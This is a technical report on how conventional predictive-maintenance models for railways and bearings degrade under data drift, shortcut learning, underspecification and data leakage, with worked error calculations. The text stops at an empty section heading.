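# Data Drift and Brittle Generalisation in Predictive Maintenance: How Conventional Machine-Learning Systems Fail and How They Are Monitored

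## How a predictive-maintenance model turns sensor readings into fault alerts

Predictive maintenance uses measurements from working equipment to estimate which parts are likely to fail, so that engineers can repair them before they break. On a railway, the equipment includes rails, sleepers, overhead wires, wheels and the motors that move the points at junctions. Each piece of monitored equipment is called an asset. Much current work relies on machine learning, in which software derives a rule for spotting faults from past examples, so no engineer has to write it by hand.

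Predictive maintenance is used alongside older approaches. *A Survey of AI-Enabled Predictive Maintenance for Railway Infrastructure* (Bris-Peñalver, Verdecia-Peña and Alonso, 2026) describes them with examples from the Spanish infrastructure manager Adif. Corrective maintenance, or repair after failure, needs little planning but usually costs the most, because breakdowns come at bad moments and damage other parts. Preventive maintenance often follows the calendar. Adif's staff may inspect and clean a track circuit, the electrical circuit that detects trains, every six months or every year, whatever its condition. In a condition-based variant, staff do the work when a measurement such as vibration or temperature reaches a set limit. Predictive maintenance also uses current and past measurements to forecast how the equipment will deteriorate.

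The last two overlap in practice. Much of what railways call prediction is early detection, where a camera picks up a loose fitting or a small crack and a crew deals with it before it gets worse. Scheduled maintenance also continues. Martin Frobisher, Network Rail's group safety and engineering director, told MPs in the Transport Committee's *Future of transport data* (2024) that every asset in the company's database has a scheduled maintenance task, and that engineers use the incoming data to review how often each task should be done.

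### From camera to repair record

Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, inspects much of its track with a system called Plain Line Pattern Recognition (PLPR). Plain line is track without points or crossings. As an example, this section follows a picture taken when an inspection train passes over a clamp on a rail joint.

The process starts with sensor readings. According to Network Rail's *How cutting-edge track technology is reducing delays for passengers* (2019), cameras under a train capture an image every 0.8 mm, or about 70,000 a second at 125 mph. Each image is a thin strip, so the raw reading is a long series of brightness values, which the system tags with a time and a position. In a typical system, software then joins the strips into a picture, corrects for speed and lighting, and discards frames spoiled by dirt or glare.

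The next step reduces the picture to features, quantities that help separate a sound asset from a faulty one. For a vibration sensor, an engineer might choose the signal's average energy and its strongest frequency. For pictures, the usual tool is a deep-learning model, a network of many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes its own features from the pixels, without anyone specifying them in advance.

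A classifier then combines the features into a score, commonly between 0 and 1. A high score means that the picture resembles the faulty clamps in the training data more than the sound ones. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a fault only if someone has checked that about four in five clamps with this score turn out to be faulty. The operator sets a threshold for alerts. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.8 produces an alert, while a score of 0.3 does not, and normally nobody examines the picture.

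Inspectors in Derby review each suspected defect that PLPR flags and pass the confirmed ones to the local track section manager, who directs the maintenance. In a press release by the supplier Machines With Vision (2026), Mark Chestney of Network Rail said that finding each suspected defect on site took an hour on average, compared with five minutes using the supplier's location tool. The crew makes the repair and records what it found. A record that establishes, by inspection or repair, whether an asset had a fault and of what kind is called a confirmed label. Engineers need these labels to train the next version of the model, and they collect them mostly for assets that the current version flagged.

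### Training and the held-out test

Most fault classifiers come from supervised training. Engineers assemble examples, each of which pairs a reading with a label, "faulty" or "healthy" in the simplest case. A training program runs the model on the examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss:

L(w) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a reading, yᵢ its label, f the model with weights w, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The program repeats the adjustment many times. The formula has no term for steel, fatigue or the mechanics of a crack, so the model can learn any pattern in the pictures that lowers the loss.

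Labels are often harder to obtain than images. IBM Research's *How IBM built an AI model to discover railroad defects* describes a model for Bane NOR, the Norwegian rail authority, which had about 600,000 images from 2023. The track was in fairly good condition, so few images showed defects, and none of those were annotated. Railway engineers helped write a catalogue of defects and picked out relevant images, which IBM's team then annotated. To find more candidates, the team searched places where defects were more likely, such as near stations, where braking and acceleration stress the rails, and ran an early version of the model on unlabelled images. IBM says the model can detect ten defects, but its published list has nine entries, and two of these, rail welds and insulated joints, are ordinary parts of a track.

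A model can score well on its training examples by fitting chance patterns in them, so engineers hold some examples back as a test set. They run the finished model on the test set and count the errors. This count is a fair estimate of future performance only if future readings come from the same sources, in the same proportions, as the test readings. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed.

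The difficulty of the test depends on how engineers divide the data. If they split one year's images at random, the test images may come from the same lines, cameras and weather as the training images, sometimes from neighbouring metres of rail. IBM Research, in an undated account, described Bane NOR's next step as validating the model on images from 2024 and 2025. That is a better check because it includes a year's change in light, dirt and wear, but it still covers only the kinds of track in the Norwegian images.

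### Counting the errors

The invented counts below describe a model that has examined 10,000 clamps, of which 100 are faulty.

| | Faulty | Healthy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of real faults that the model flags, is 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision, the share of alerts that are real faults, is 90 of 288, or about 31%. The false-alarm rate, the share of healthy clamps that the model flags, is 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Accuracy, the share of all clamps that the model classifies correctly, is about 98%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that never flagged anything would reach 99% on the same clamps and find no faults.

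Precision also depends on how common faults are. If r is recall, a the false-alarm rate and π the share of assets with a fault, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + a(1 − π))

If recall stays at 90% and the false-alarm rate at 2%, but only 10 clamps in 10,000 are faulty, precision falls to about 4%. Rail breaks are similarly rare, and according to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, software that looks for their precursors is expected at first to identify far more sites than actually break. For the same reason, test sets in which engineers have deliberately gathered defects, as they must when faults are scarce, will overstate precision on the line.

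An operator who lowers the threshold catches more faults but also sends more people to inspect healthy track. If p is the probability that an asset is faulty, M the cost of a missed fault and F the cost of a false alarm, an inspection pays on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed fault costs 200 times as much as a wasted visit, the railway should inspect at any probability above about 0.5%. For assets right at that probability, it accepts 200 wasted visits for each fault found. A desk review like the one in Derby reduces F, because looking at a picture costs far less than a trip to the track, so it justifies an even lower threshold.

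Real costs are hard to put into the formula, but some figures suggest their scale. *Keeping customers moving* (2026), by LNER, which runs long-distance trains on Britain's East Coast Main Line, reports that a track defect in Cambridgeshire in January 2026 caused over 10,000 minutes of delay after a driver noticed it. A week later, an automatic camera system found a minor fault near Retford, and engineers repaired it overnight with no delay. The comparison may overstate the cameras' benefit, because nobody knows how the Retford fault would have developed. False alerts also have consequences, such as the hour of searching that Chestney described and the risk to people on the track. Railway PRO's *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect* describes a false alert in July 2026, when the inspection system on an LNER train flagged a snake crossing the line. There were no reports of disruption.

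A missed fault can have much worse consequences than delay. At Porthkerry in South Wales, in October 2014, a rail collapsed under a loaded coal train and derailed its last two wagons, without injuries. *Derailment at Porthkerry* (2015), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traced the collapse to impurities that had been in the steel since manufacture. Regular inspections had missed the defect. An inspection for a different type of defect found it two months before the accident, but Network Rail's standards allowed 52 weeks to replace the rail, according to RAIB. Recall measures whether faults are detected, so it captures the first failure but not the second, in which a detected fault was given too little urgency.

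### Railway deployments in 2026

These models are conventional in that engineers trained each one for a single task. A clamp classifier, for example, takes a picture of a clamp and returns a score. It has no output for "this is a different kind of clamp", and unless engineers add a separate check, it will return a score even for a picture of a snake. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, accepts almost any text and can answer questions on subjects its developers never singled out.

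PLPR is the longest-running of the deployments described here. According to Network Rail, trains with the system had replaced manual inspection on 8,500 miles of track by 2019. The software flags suspected faults, people confirm them, and local managers direct the work. Some track is still inspected entirely by people. A Network Rail standard listed by GlobalSpec, since withdrawn, excluded points and crossings, jointed track, several types of fastening, and rails painted white against the heat. White paint greatly changes how a rail looks in an image, even though it hardly changes the rail mechanically.

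The best public figures on PLPR's errors come from *Technology Adoption in Network Rail* (2023), by the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. The system led to more than 130,000 inspections of suspect clamps a year, and nearly half were false positives caused by debris, so its precision was little more than 50%. Network Rail then added a deep-learning model for clamps, aiming to cut false positives by 85%, and reported a cut of 95–98%. If the number of real faults found stayed the same, precision also rose to about 95–98%.

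The regulator's review states that the trial sustained detection accuracy, but it gives no recall figure and bases its account on an interview with the Network Rail manager responsible for data collection. Inspectors from the company's own information department helped to validate the algorithm. From the description, the new model appears to filter the suspected faults flagged by the older software. If so, it cannot find faults that the older software missed, and it can discard some that the older software caught. The review is therefore good evidence that the railway adopted the model and that the inspectors' workload fell (the team lost six examiners), but it relies on the operator's account for missed faults.

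LNER's trains carry newer equipment that reports to Network Rail. One system, AIVR, photographs the track from beneath two trains and covers most of the company's network of nearly 1,000 miles each week. Another, PANDAS, monitors the contact between the train's roof-mounted current collector and the overhead wire. Both flag possible damage, and Network Rail's engineers choose what to repair and when. LNER says PANDAS led to the removal of 19 overhead-line defects in twelve months and avoided at least 11 days of delay. The delay figure is an estimate. Engineers believe the defects would have caused at least four serious failures, and that number was multiplied by the typical delay for each.

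In Singapore the operator SMRT is introducing a broader platform called Jarvis, and accounts of its progress differ. The Straits Times' *What it takes to engineer an ‘uneventful’ train ride for commuters* (2026), paid content produced with SMRT, says Jarvis was rolled out in January 2026. In April the technology supplier Oracle (2026) still called it a pilot project, and Computer Weekly's *SMRT taps AI and analytics to predict rail faults and speed up maintenance* described a first phase with more than 50 engineers. Jarvis combines machine-learning models, which search maintenance and sensor data for signs of deterioration, with a language model, which answers engineers' questions and retrieves repair procedures. Only the former are conventional systems as this report uses the term. Jarvis can direct a crew to a particular points motor and suggest next steps, and the engineers do the work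 in a nightly window of about three hours. Albert Soh, who led the development, acknowledges that Jarvis cannot predict every type of failure, because some electrical parts give no warning.

There is no known independent measurement of Jarvis's recall or precision. Singapore's trains averaged more than one million train-kilometres between failures from 2019 onwards, according to the Rail Reliability Taskforce (2025), a joint body of the transport authority and the operators. Jarvis was introduced in 2026, so that record is not evidence of its performance. The taskforce also found several separate monitoring systems, bought at different times from different manufacturers. An independent panel, whose advice LTA (2025) published, expected comprehensive monitoring across the network to take several years.

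BINDT's *RAIB issues remote monitoring sensor warning* reports that the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) issued urgent advice in December 2025, after a passenger train derailed in November. RAIB warned that Network Rail's lineside sensors might fail to detect a slope failure in some circumstances. The warning concerned sensors on earthworks and is little evidence about image classifiers, but it shows that a monitoring system can fail to raise an alert when a fault is present.

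A lack of alerts is even harder to interpret when the assets change. Gulf News' *The next big railway revolution may happen on existing tracks*, an opinion article, argues that systems trained on European data miss important signals in the Gulf, where sand fouls the track bed and rails can run thirty degrees hotter than the air. It offers no error rates, and its author has worked on a rival system. The same doubt arises when a railway installs a different rail steel from the one on which its model learned to recognise faults. The operator then has to find out whether the model still detects cracks, and decide how to inspect the new rail in the meantime.

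## The ways operating data come to differ from training data

Operating data often differ from the data used to test a model. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) finds that many methods do well in controlled experiments but less well outside them. In *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, Jourdan (2024) gives two general reasons why operating data differ from training data. Training data are finite, so they cover only some of the conditions that equipment will meet. The equipment and its surroundings also keep changing after engineers collect the data.

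Gaps in the training data's coverage exist from the first day of service. The IBM team that built Bane NOR's model looked for defects near stations, so stations probably make up a larger share of the training images than of the Norwegian rail network. *Continual learning for predictive maintenance* (Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem when most of the data come from machines in one place, with its own temperature and humidity. A distribution shift is any difference between the statistical pattern of the training data and that of the operating data. Data drift is a distribution shift that develops during operation.

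Some notation makes the differences exact. Let x be a reading and y the true state of the asset, such as "faulty" or "healthy". P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that reading together with that state in the training data, and Q(x, y) is the same probability in operation. A shift means that P and Q differ. Either one can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x) is how common each reading is, and P(y|x) is the probability that an asset is faulty or healthy given its reading. P(y) is how common faults are, and P(x|y) is the distribution of readings that faulty or healthy assets produce.

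### Which part of the data changes

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | A maintenance cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each reading is | The chance of a fault, given the reading | Winter light, or a move to a hotter climate |
| Label shift | How common faults are | The readings that each state produces | A renewal programme removes worn clamps |
| Concept shift | The chance of a fault, given the reading | In the pure case, how common each reading is | Heavier trains make the same crack more dangerous |
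| New fault class | A fault appears that had no training examples | Often, the readings from known faults | A new fastening breaks in a new way |

Covariate shift can reduce accuracy even though the right answer for any given picture has not changed. A model only approximates P(y|x), and the approximation is usually worst where training examples were few. Suppose a model that detects faulty clamps has 92% recall on dry track and 72% on wet track. If a tenth of the faulty clamps in its test set were wet, its overall recall is 90%. In a rainy month, when half the faulty clamps are wet, the change in weather alone lowers recall to 82%. The drop can be larger if the network relies on incidental features of dry track, a fault known as shortcut learning.

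Concept shift is more serious, because even a model that was exactly right before becomes wrong. For example, a model might use a crack's measured length to estimate how likely a rail is to break within a year. If the railway introduces heavier trains, a crack of the same length grows faster, and the old estimate is too low. If the model instead only labelled images as "cracked" or "not cracked", heavier trains would not change the correct label for a given image, although they might make cracks more common. A new maintenance standard can also cause concept shift. If a railway lowers the maximum crack length it tolerates, some readings that used to count as healthy immediately count as faulty.

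Operating data may also contain a fault class that was absent from training. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define such a class as one whose probability was zero at the earlier time and is above zero later. Suppose a classifier has the outputs "sound", "loose" and "missing", and the railway installs a fastening with a plastic insert that can split. The classifier has to divide its score among its three outputs, and a split insert may well receive a high score for "sound". Engineers cannot correct this by adjusting the old fault frequencies, because the training data contain no examples of split inserts.

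Technical authors use these terms inconsistently, so it is best to check the formula each paper gives. "Concept drift" causes the most confusion. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies it to any change in P(x, y), as do Jourdan and Webb and colleagues. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) sets out an older scheme in which "dataset shift" is the general term and "concept shift" means a changed relationship between readings and labels. "Label shift" is also used inconsistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it in the usual way but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class, and *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) also uses the term for samples from unknown classes.

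The formulas also overlap, because, as *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) points out, a change in any one of the four factors forces a change in at least one other. Label shift in particular usually changes P(y|x), since an ambiguous reading is less likely to mean a fault when faults are rare. "Concept shift" here therefore means a change in P(y|x) beyond what a change in fault frequency would produce on its own.

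Souza and colleagues describe a scheme from Moreno-Torres that also ties the kind of shift to the direction of cause. Label shift fits cases where the label causes the input. A crack causes its appearance in an image, as a disease causes symptoms, so the number of cracks can change while each one looks the same. Covariate shift fits better when the inputs are causes, as when a model predicts failure from a rail's age and the tonnage it carries. Webb and colleagues doubt the value of this rule because real tasks mix both kinds of input. Their objection seems right for a model that uses both tonnage and images, but the rule is still useful for a classifier that uses only images.

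### When faults become rarer

Label shift is the easiest kind to illustrate with numbers. For example, a model might monitor 100,000 assets with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% when a renewal programme cuts the share of faulty assets from 1% to 0.2%.

| | 1% faulty | 0.2% faulty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty assets | 1,000 | 200 |
| Faults flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Faults missed | 100 | 20 |
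| Healthy assets flagged | 1,980 | 1,996 |
| Total alerts | 2,880 | 2,176 |
| Precision | 31% | 8% |

The model is unchanged and separates faulty from healthy assets exactly as well as before. Precision falls because the number of real faults drops by four-fifths while the number of healthy assets, and therefore of false alarms, hardly changes. Crews now make eleven wasted visits for each fault found, up from about two, although accuracy stays at about 98%.

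A rise in faults has the opposite effect. If 3% of the assets become faulty, the model finds 2,700 faults and raises 1,940 false alarms, so precision climbs to 58%. This can mislead a manager who watches only precision, because the model also misses 300 faults, three times as many as at the start.

The model's scores also lose their meaning. Under label shift the odds of a fault, given the reading, change by a fixed factor:

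new odds = old odds × [Q(faulty) / Q(healthy)] ÷ [P(faulty) / P(healthy)]

In the example, the factor is about 0.2. A score of 0.8, which used to mean an 80% chance of a fault (odds of 4 to 1), now means a chance of about 44%. The effect on workload is greater at low thresholds. For assets at the 0.5% threshold in the earlier cost example, wasted visits per fault rise from 200 to about 1,000.

If the shift really is a pure label shift, the alerts reveal the new fault frequency without any inspections. The flagged share of assets equals rπ + a(1 − π), with r for recall, a for the false-alarm rate and π for the faulty share, so

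π = (flagged share − a) / (r − a)

With 2.176% of assets flagged, this gives the correct figure of 0.2%. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 1.8% rather than 2%, the same alert count implies that 0.43% of assets are faulty, more than twice as many. The calculation also assumes that the mix of faults has not changed. A renewal programme that removes the obvious defects and leaves the subtle ones will lower recall, so the alert count will understate the number of faults.

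### One event, several kinds of shift

Real events, such as a sensor replacement, often fit more than one of these definitions. Suppose a model flags any axle bearing that reads above 80°C, and a crew replaces the sensor with one that reads 5 degrees high. A healthy bearing at 77°C now reads 82°C and triggers an alert. If the new sensor instead reads 5 degrees low, a faulty bearing at 83°C reads 78°C and triggers no alert. In both cases the bearings are unchanged, but the distribution of readings has shifted, and so has the chance of a fault at a given reading.

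Souza and colleagues report that Moreno-Torres considered such double changes rare and perhaps impossible to deal with. Souza and colleagues see no reason to believe the changes are rare, since moving all readings in one direction is enough to cause one. A miscalibrated sensor does this, so their view is more plausible for maintenance data.

Researchers also classify sensor faults differently. Hodge and colleagues list them as a cause of covariate shift, while Jourdan gives an uncalibrated sensor as an example of concept drift. The type of fault probably explains the difference. If a lens blurs but an inspector can still see the crack in the picture, the correct label stays the same, whereas a thermometer that reads high changes which label is correct for a given reading.

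The shift caused by improving a component can be just as hard to classify. Webb and colleagues imagine two products that each make up half of the output and have a defect rate of 10%. The maker then halves the defect rate of one, and the overall rate falls to 7.5%. A manager who saw only the overall rate might diagnose label shift and apply the odds correction above, which would give every item an estimate of 7.5%. The true rates are 5% for the improved product and 10% for the other, so the correction would understate the risk in the unchanged product.

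Different causes of drift need different remedies. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, used a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. When the camera degrades, the images become grainy, but the aircraft's deviations from the centre line follow the same pattern as before. At a new airport, both the images and the deviations change. The degraded camera needs replacing, while the new airport calls for more data and retraining. A railway with cameras on two trains, as LNER has, can make a similar check. If only one train's pictures of a route have changed, the cause is more likely to be the camera than the track.

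Software can also change the data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a module that needs temperatures in Celsius but receives them from another module in Fahrenheit. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate faults in the data pipeline from real changes in the population, because either can cause the same shift in the inputs. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this generally improved estimates of the model's current performance. The benefit is less certain for naturally occurring faults.

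### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The speed of a change affects how much warning an operator gets. A sensor failure, or a software update that alters how images are processed, shifts the data suddenly. Ageing changes the data more slowly. In one of Jourdan's milling experiments, the machine's components aged enough between runs to change the data. Webb and colleagues let the user decide how quickly a change must happen to count as sudden, since a limit that suits one data stream may be wrong for another.

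Slow change comes in two forms. In what Souza and colleagues call incremental drift, the data pass through intermediate stages, as when a lens gets a little dirtier each week. In gradual drift, old and new conditions exist side by side and the new ones become more frequent. Replacement programmes work this way. If f is the share of assets already replaced, then

Q(x, y) = (1 − f) × old distribution + f × new distribution

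Suppose a model has 90% recall on an old type of points motor and 50% on its replacement, and that both types fail equally often. When a tenth of the motors are new, overall recall is 86%. A manager could easily mistake the drop from 90% for random variation, although the model already misses half the faults in the new motors. Overall recall declines slowly as motors are replaced, even though the loss on each replaced motor is sudden, so it helps to track recall separately for each type of component.

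Seasons bring recurring change. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) argues that a regular cycle of hot summers and cold winters is not drift, because people can foresee it. This argument works for a model trained on several years of data, but if all the training images come from one summer, the first winter is a distribution shift whether or not it is called drift. The cycle also varies. Webb and colleagues note that winter can start on a different date and last longer from one year to the next.

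Some railway evidence suggests that fault detection performance depends on more than season and load. *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance* (2025) compared fault detection across groups of data that differed in season, train speed and wagon load. In three groups the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 or 1.00. Two other groups both covered fully loaded trains in summer, yet performance differed noticeably between them. The study suggests noise, types of defect or train schedules as possible reasons.

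An odd reading may be an outlier rather than drift. The snake on the LNER line, for example, was a single strange input in an otherwise unchanged stream. Other changes are temporary shifts, which Hurtado and colleagues link to faults in related components that engineers later fix. Retraining a model on data from such a shift may be a mistake, because the old conditions will return.

### How large the error can become

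It would be useful to know in advance how badly a shift will affect a model. The best-known general result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h, let ε_P(h) be the share of readings that it misclassifies under the old conditions and ε_Q(h) the share under the new ones. Then

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The old error ε_P(h) is the easy part, because engineers can estimate it from a labelled test set.

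The divergence d(P, Q) measures how far the inputs have changed in ways that matter to this type of model. Any two models of this type, such as two versions of a network with different weights, disagree on some fraction of the old readings and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all possible pairs of models. Calculating it requires no labels, because it depends only on whether two models give the same answer.

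The last term, λ, is the sum ε_P(h*) + ε_Q(h*), where h* is the model with the lowest combined error on the two sets of conditions. If λ is large, no single model of this type works well on both the old and the new assets.

On new readings, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_Q(h) is at most ε_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of the divergence, that rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than on old readings. On old readings, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*) of the time. Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

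To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier to tell old readings from new ones. If it does no better than chance, it has detected no divergence. If it separates them perfectly, half the divergence is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate. A large estimate does not prove harm, because a classifier could easily separate white-painted rails from bare ones while a crack detector might work on both. A small estimate may be too low, because the best possible separator is usually too hard to compute and a weaker one understates the divergence.

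The full theorem also includes an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the model's flexibility. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models of a given type can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million readings from each set of conditions, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 0.68. Deep networks generally have a far higher VC dimension, so for them the bound indicates which factors matter but cannot forecast the error rate.

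The bound also allows a model to miss every rare fault, because it limits total misclassifications, and missed faults are a tiny share of them. In the earlier example with 1% of assets faulty, the old error is 2.1%. If half the divergence were 5% and λ were 1%, the new error would be at most about 8%. A model that missed every fault and kept its 2% false-alarm rate would misclassify only 3% of assets, well within the limit.

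The term λ is the hardest to deal with. Ben-David and colleagues expect the rule that links readings to labels to change little in practice, for example in spam filtering, where users broadly agree on what counts as spam. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume λ is small but should not ignore it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that making old and new inputs look more alike can fail when no model has a low error on both. Assuming that λ is small is reasonable for pictures of the same clamp in different weather, because an inspector would judge them by the same rule, but much less so for a component that fails by a different mechanism.

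Unlabelled readings are not enough to determine λ. If the new readings look exactly like the old ones but every label has reversed, the divergence is zero, yet a model that was wrong 2% of the time is now wrong 98% of the time. Any model's error rates on the old and new data add up to 100%, so λ is 1. The readings would be identical if no label had changed, and the model would then work as before. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the true state of some of the new assets. On a railway that means inspections, which take time, and a repair made before anyone records the fault can destroy the evidence. Until crews have examined some of the new assets, including ones that the model passed as healthy, the railway can only assume a value for λ.

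## Why models with high test scores fail on unfamiliar equipment

The same distribution shift can cause one model to fail and not another, depending on which features each model relies on. On white-painted rail, a crack detector that relies on the brightness of the steel will probably fail, while one that relies on the shape of the crack may still work. A model shows brittle generalisation when it is highly accurate on data like its training data but much less accurate on data that differ in ways an engineer might think minor.

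An ordinary held-out test often gives brittle and robust models the same score, so an operator cannot rely on it to identify a brittle model before installation. The clearest evidence comes from research on rolling bearings. Several universities have published vibration recordings of undamaged and damaged bearings, and other researchers have used these recordings to repeat well-known tests under stricter rules. The recordings come from laboratory rigs, so they are better evidence of how tests go wrong than of error rates on a railway.

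### Shortcut learning

During training, a model can lower its loss by using any cue that accompanies faults. Suppose a laboratory records healthy bearings on one day and faulty bearings on the next, after a technician remounts the sensor. The new mounting resonates at 3 kHz, so every faulty recording contains a strong 3 kHz tone. The fault itself produces only a faint pattern of clicks. Early in training, weights that respond to the tone reduce the loss fastest. Once the model can use the tone to separate the two groups, the loss is close to zero, so learning to detect the clicks can reduce it very little further.

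Held-out recordings from the same two days contain the same tone, so the test score is high. On another machine, the tone depends on how someone mounted the sensor, not on the bearing's condition. The model then misses faulty bearings that lack the tone and flags healthy ones that have it. This is shortcut learning, a term that became common after a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. Running speed can also become a shortcut if technicians ran the damaged bearings more slowly. So can a sensor's background noise, if that sensor was on the faulty machine.

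Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, built a simulation in which the shortcut is the identity of the bearing. It has 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 readings from each. Three features indicate faults, averaging 1.5 for a faulty bearing and 0 for a healthy one. Another 48 features each identify a single bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

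The best rule that uses only the three real features is to average them and flag any result above 0.75. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the highest possible accuracy is

Φ(0.75 × √3) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 90.3%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The markers are much easier to read. A threshold of 4 is four standard deviations from either average, so a rule that identifies the bearing and repeats its training label is almost never wrong about a bearing in the training set. It is useless for a new bearing, whose marker had no connection with any label in training.

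On these data, Vieira and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of all 51 features, and a small decision tree, which reaches its answer after at most three yes-or-no questions about single features. On fresh readings from the training bearings, the regression did better, though both scored above 90.3%, which is impossible without using the markers. On new bearings, the tree did better once the training set had at least four bearings, because three questions are too few to identify many individual bearings. An engineer who tested on familiar bearings would therefore have chosen the worse model. The simulated markers are deliberately strong, so the experiment shows how this failure happens but not how common it is.

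### Underspecification

Two models can reach the same test score by relying on different cues, and then behave differently on new equipment. This happens when the training and test data vary too little to show which cues a model should use. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper.

For example, suppose a failing points motor draws extra current and also whines. Let c₁ be 1 when the current is high and 0 otherwise, and let c₂ be 1 when the motor whines and 0 otherwise. A simple model computes

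score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

and raises an alert when the score is at least 1. In the training data the two signs always occur together, so any weights that add up to 2 give every failing motor a score of 2 and every healthy motor a score of 0. The railway then buys motors with a quieter gearbox, which do not whine even when they are failing.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Score of a failing old motor | Score of a failing new motor | Result on new motors |
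|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | Finds every fault |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | Finds every fault, with no margin |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 0 | Misses every fault |

No test on the old motors can distinguish these models. The divergence term in the Ben-David bound allows for this. The model that misses every fault relies on whining, which is a real symptom in the old motors and not an accident of data collection like the 3 kHz tone. Adding a few examples of failing motors that do not whine to the training data would raise this model's loss and push it towards using the current instead.

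In a deep network, chance partly determines which of the equally good solutions training reaches. The weights start at random values and the examples are usually processed in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. A strict test for underspecification would be to train the same network several times, changing only the seed, check that the versions score equally on familiar data, and then compare them on unfamiliar data.

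Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, came close to this design. They set up six tests in which some condition changed between training and testing, and ran their chosen networks with three seeds each. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores. When only the motor's load changed, which also changed its speed slightly, all three runs scored 1.00. In another test, a network trained on artificially damaged bearings had to diagnose bearings that had worn out in accelerated life tests. The three runs averaged 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

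The seed had a larger effect than the difference of up to 5% that Knap and colleagues describe, because three results with a standard deviation of 0.05 must span more than 0.08 from worst to best. It is less certain that underspecification caused the spread, because the two tests used different networks and the paper does not give the repeated runs' scores on familiar data.

The ranking of model types also changed. The multilayer perceptron, a simple network, was the weakest of eight model types when the load changed and the strongest when the size of the fault changed. Knap and colleagues retrained the models for each test, so the result applies to model types, not individual trained models. It still suggests that an engineer who chooses a model type by its score under one kind of change may choose badly for another.

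### How one bearing ends up in both training and test sets

The most widely used bearing recordings come from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in the United States. Its researchers used electrical discharges to cut small pits, from 0.007 to 0.028 inches across, into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. They fitted each damaged bearing at the drive end or the fan end of an electric motor and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. The recordings for each combination of fault type, fault size and location come from a single physical bearing.

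Models work on short extracts, so researchers cut each recording into windows. A ten-second recording at 12,000 readings a second gives 58 windows of 2,048 readings each. If researchers randomly assign 80% of the windows to training, a typical test window has a 96% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The two windows come from the same bearing in the same mounting, a fraction of a second apart. Many researchers also let windows overlap, so that training and test windows share some readings.

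This is a form of data leakage, in which flaws in how researchers collect, sample or prepare data create a link between inputs and labels that will not exist in service. Dividing the recordings by load keeps neighbouring windows together, but the same bearings still appear in both the training and test sets. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that the CWRU data contain only one healthy configuration, so any division of the recordings causes leakage.

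A model that has learned to identify individual bearings could be dangerous even when an operator monitors the same bearing for years, as operators often do. If the bearing was healthy in the training data, the model may continue to classify it as healthy after it develops a fault. A test on familiar bearings would miss this problem and give the model a high score, because each bearing's label stays the same between training and testing.

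Leakage is still common in published work. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight divided their data at random, nine by a condition such as load, and one did not explain its method. All 18 reported results above 94%, and most were above 99%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, all from one journal. But earlier reviews found the same pattern. One that Vieira and colleagues cite found that 40 of 41 studies using the CWRU data had designs open to this bias.

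### Re-evaluations with separate bearings

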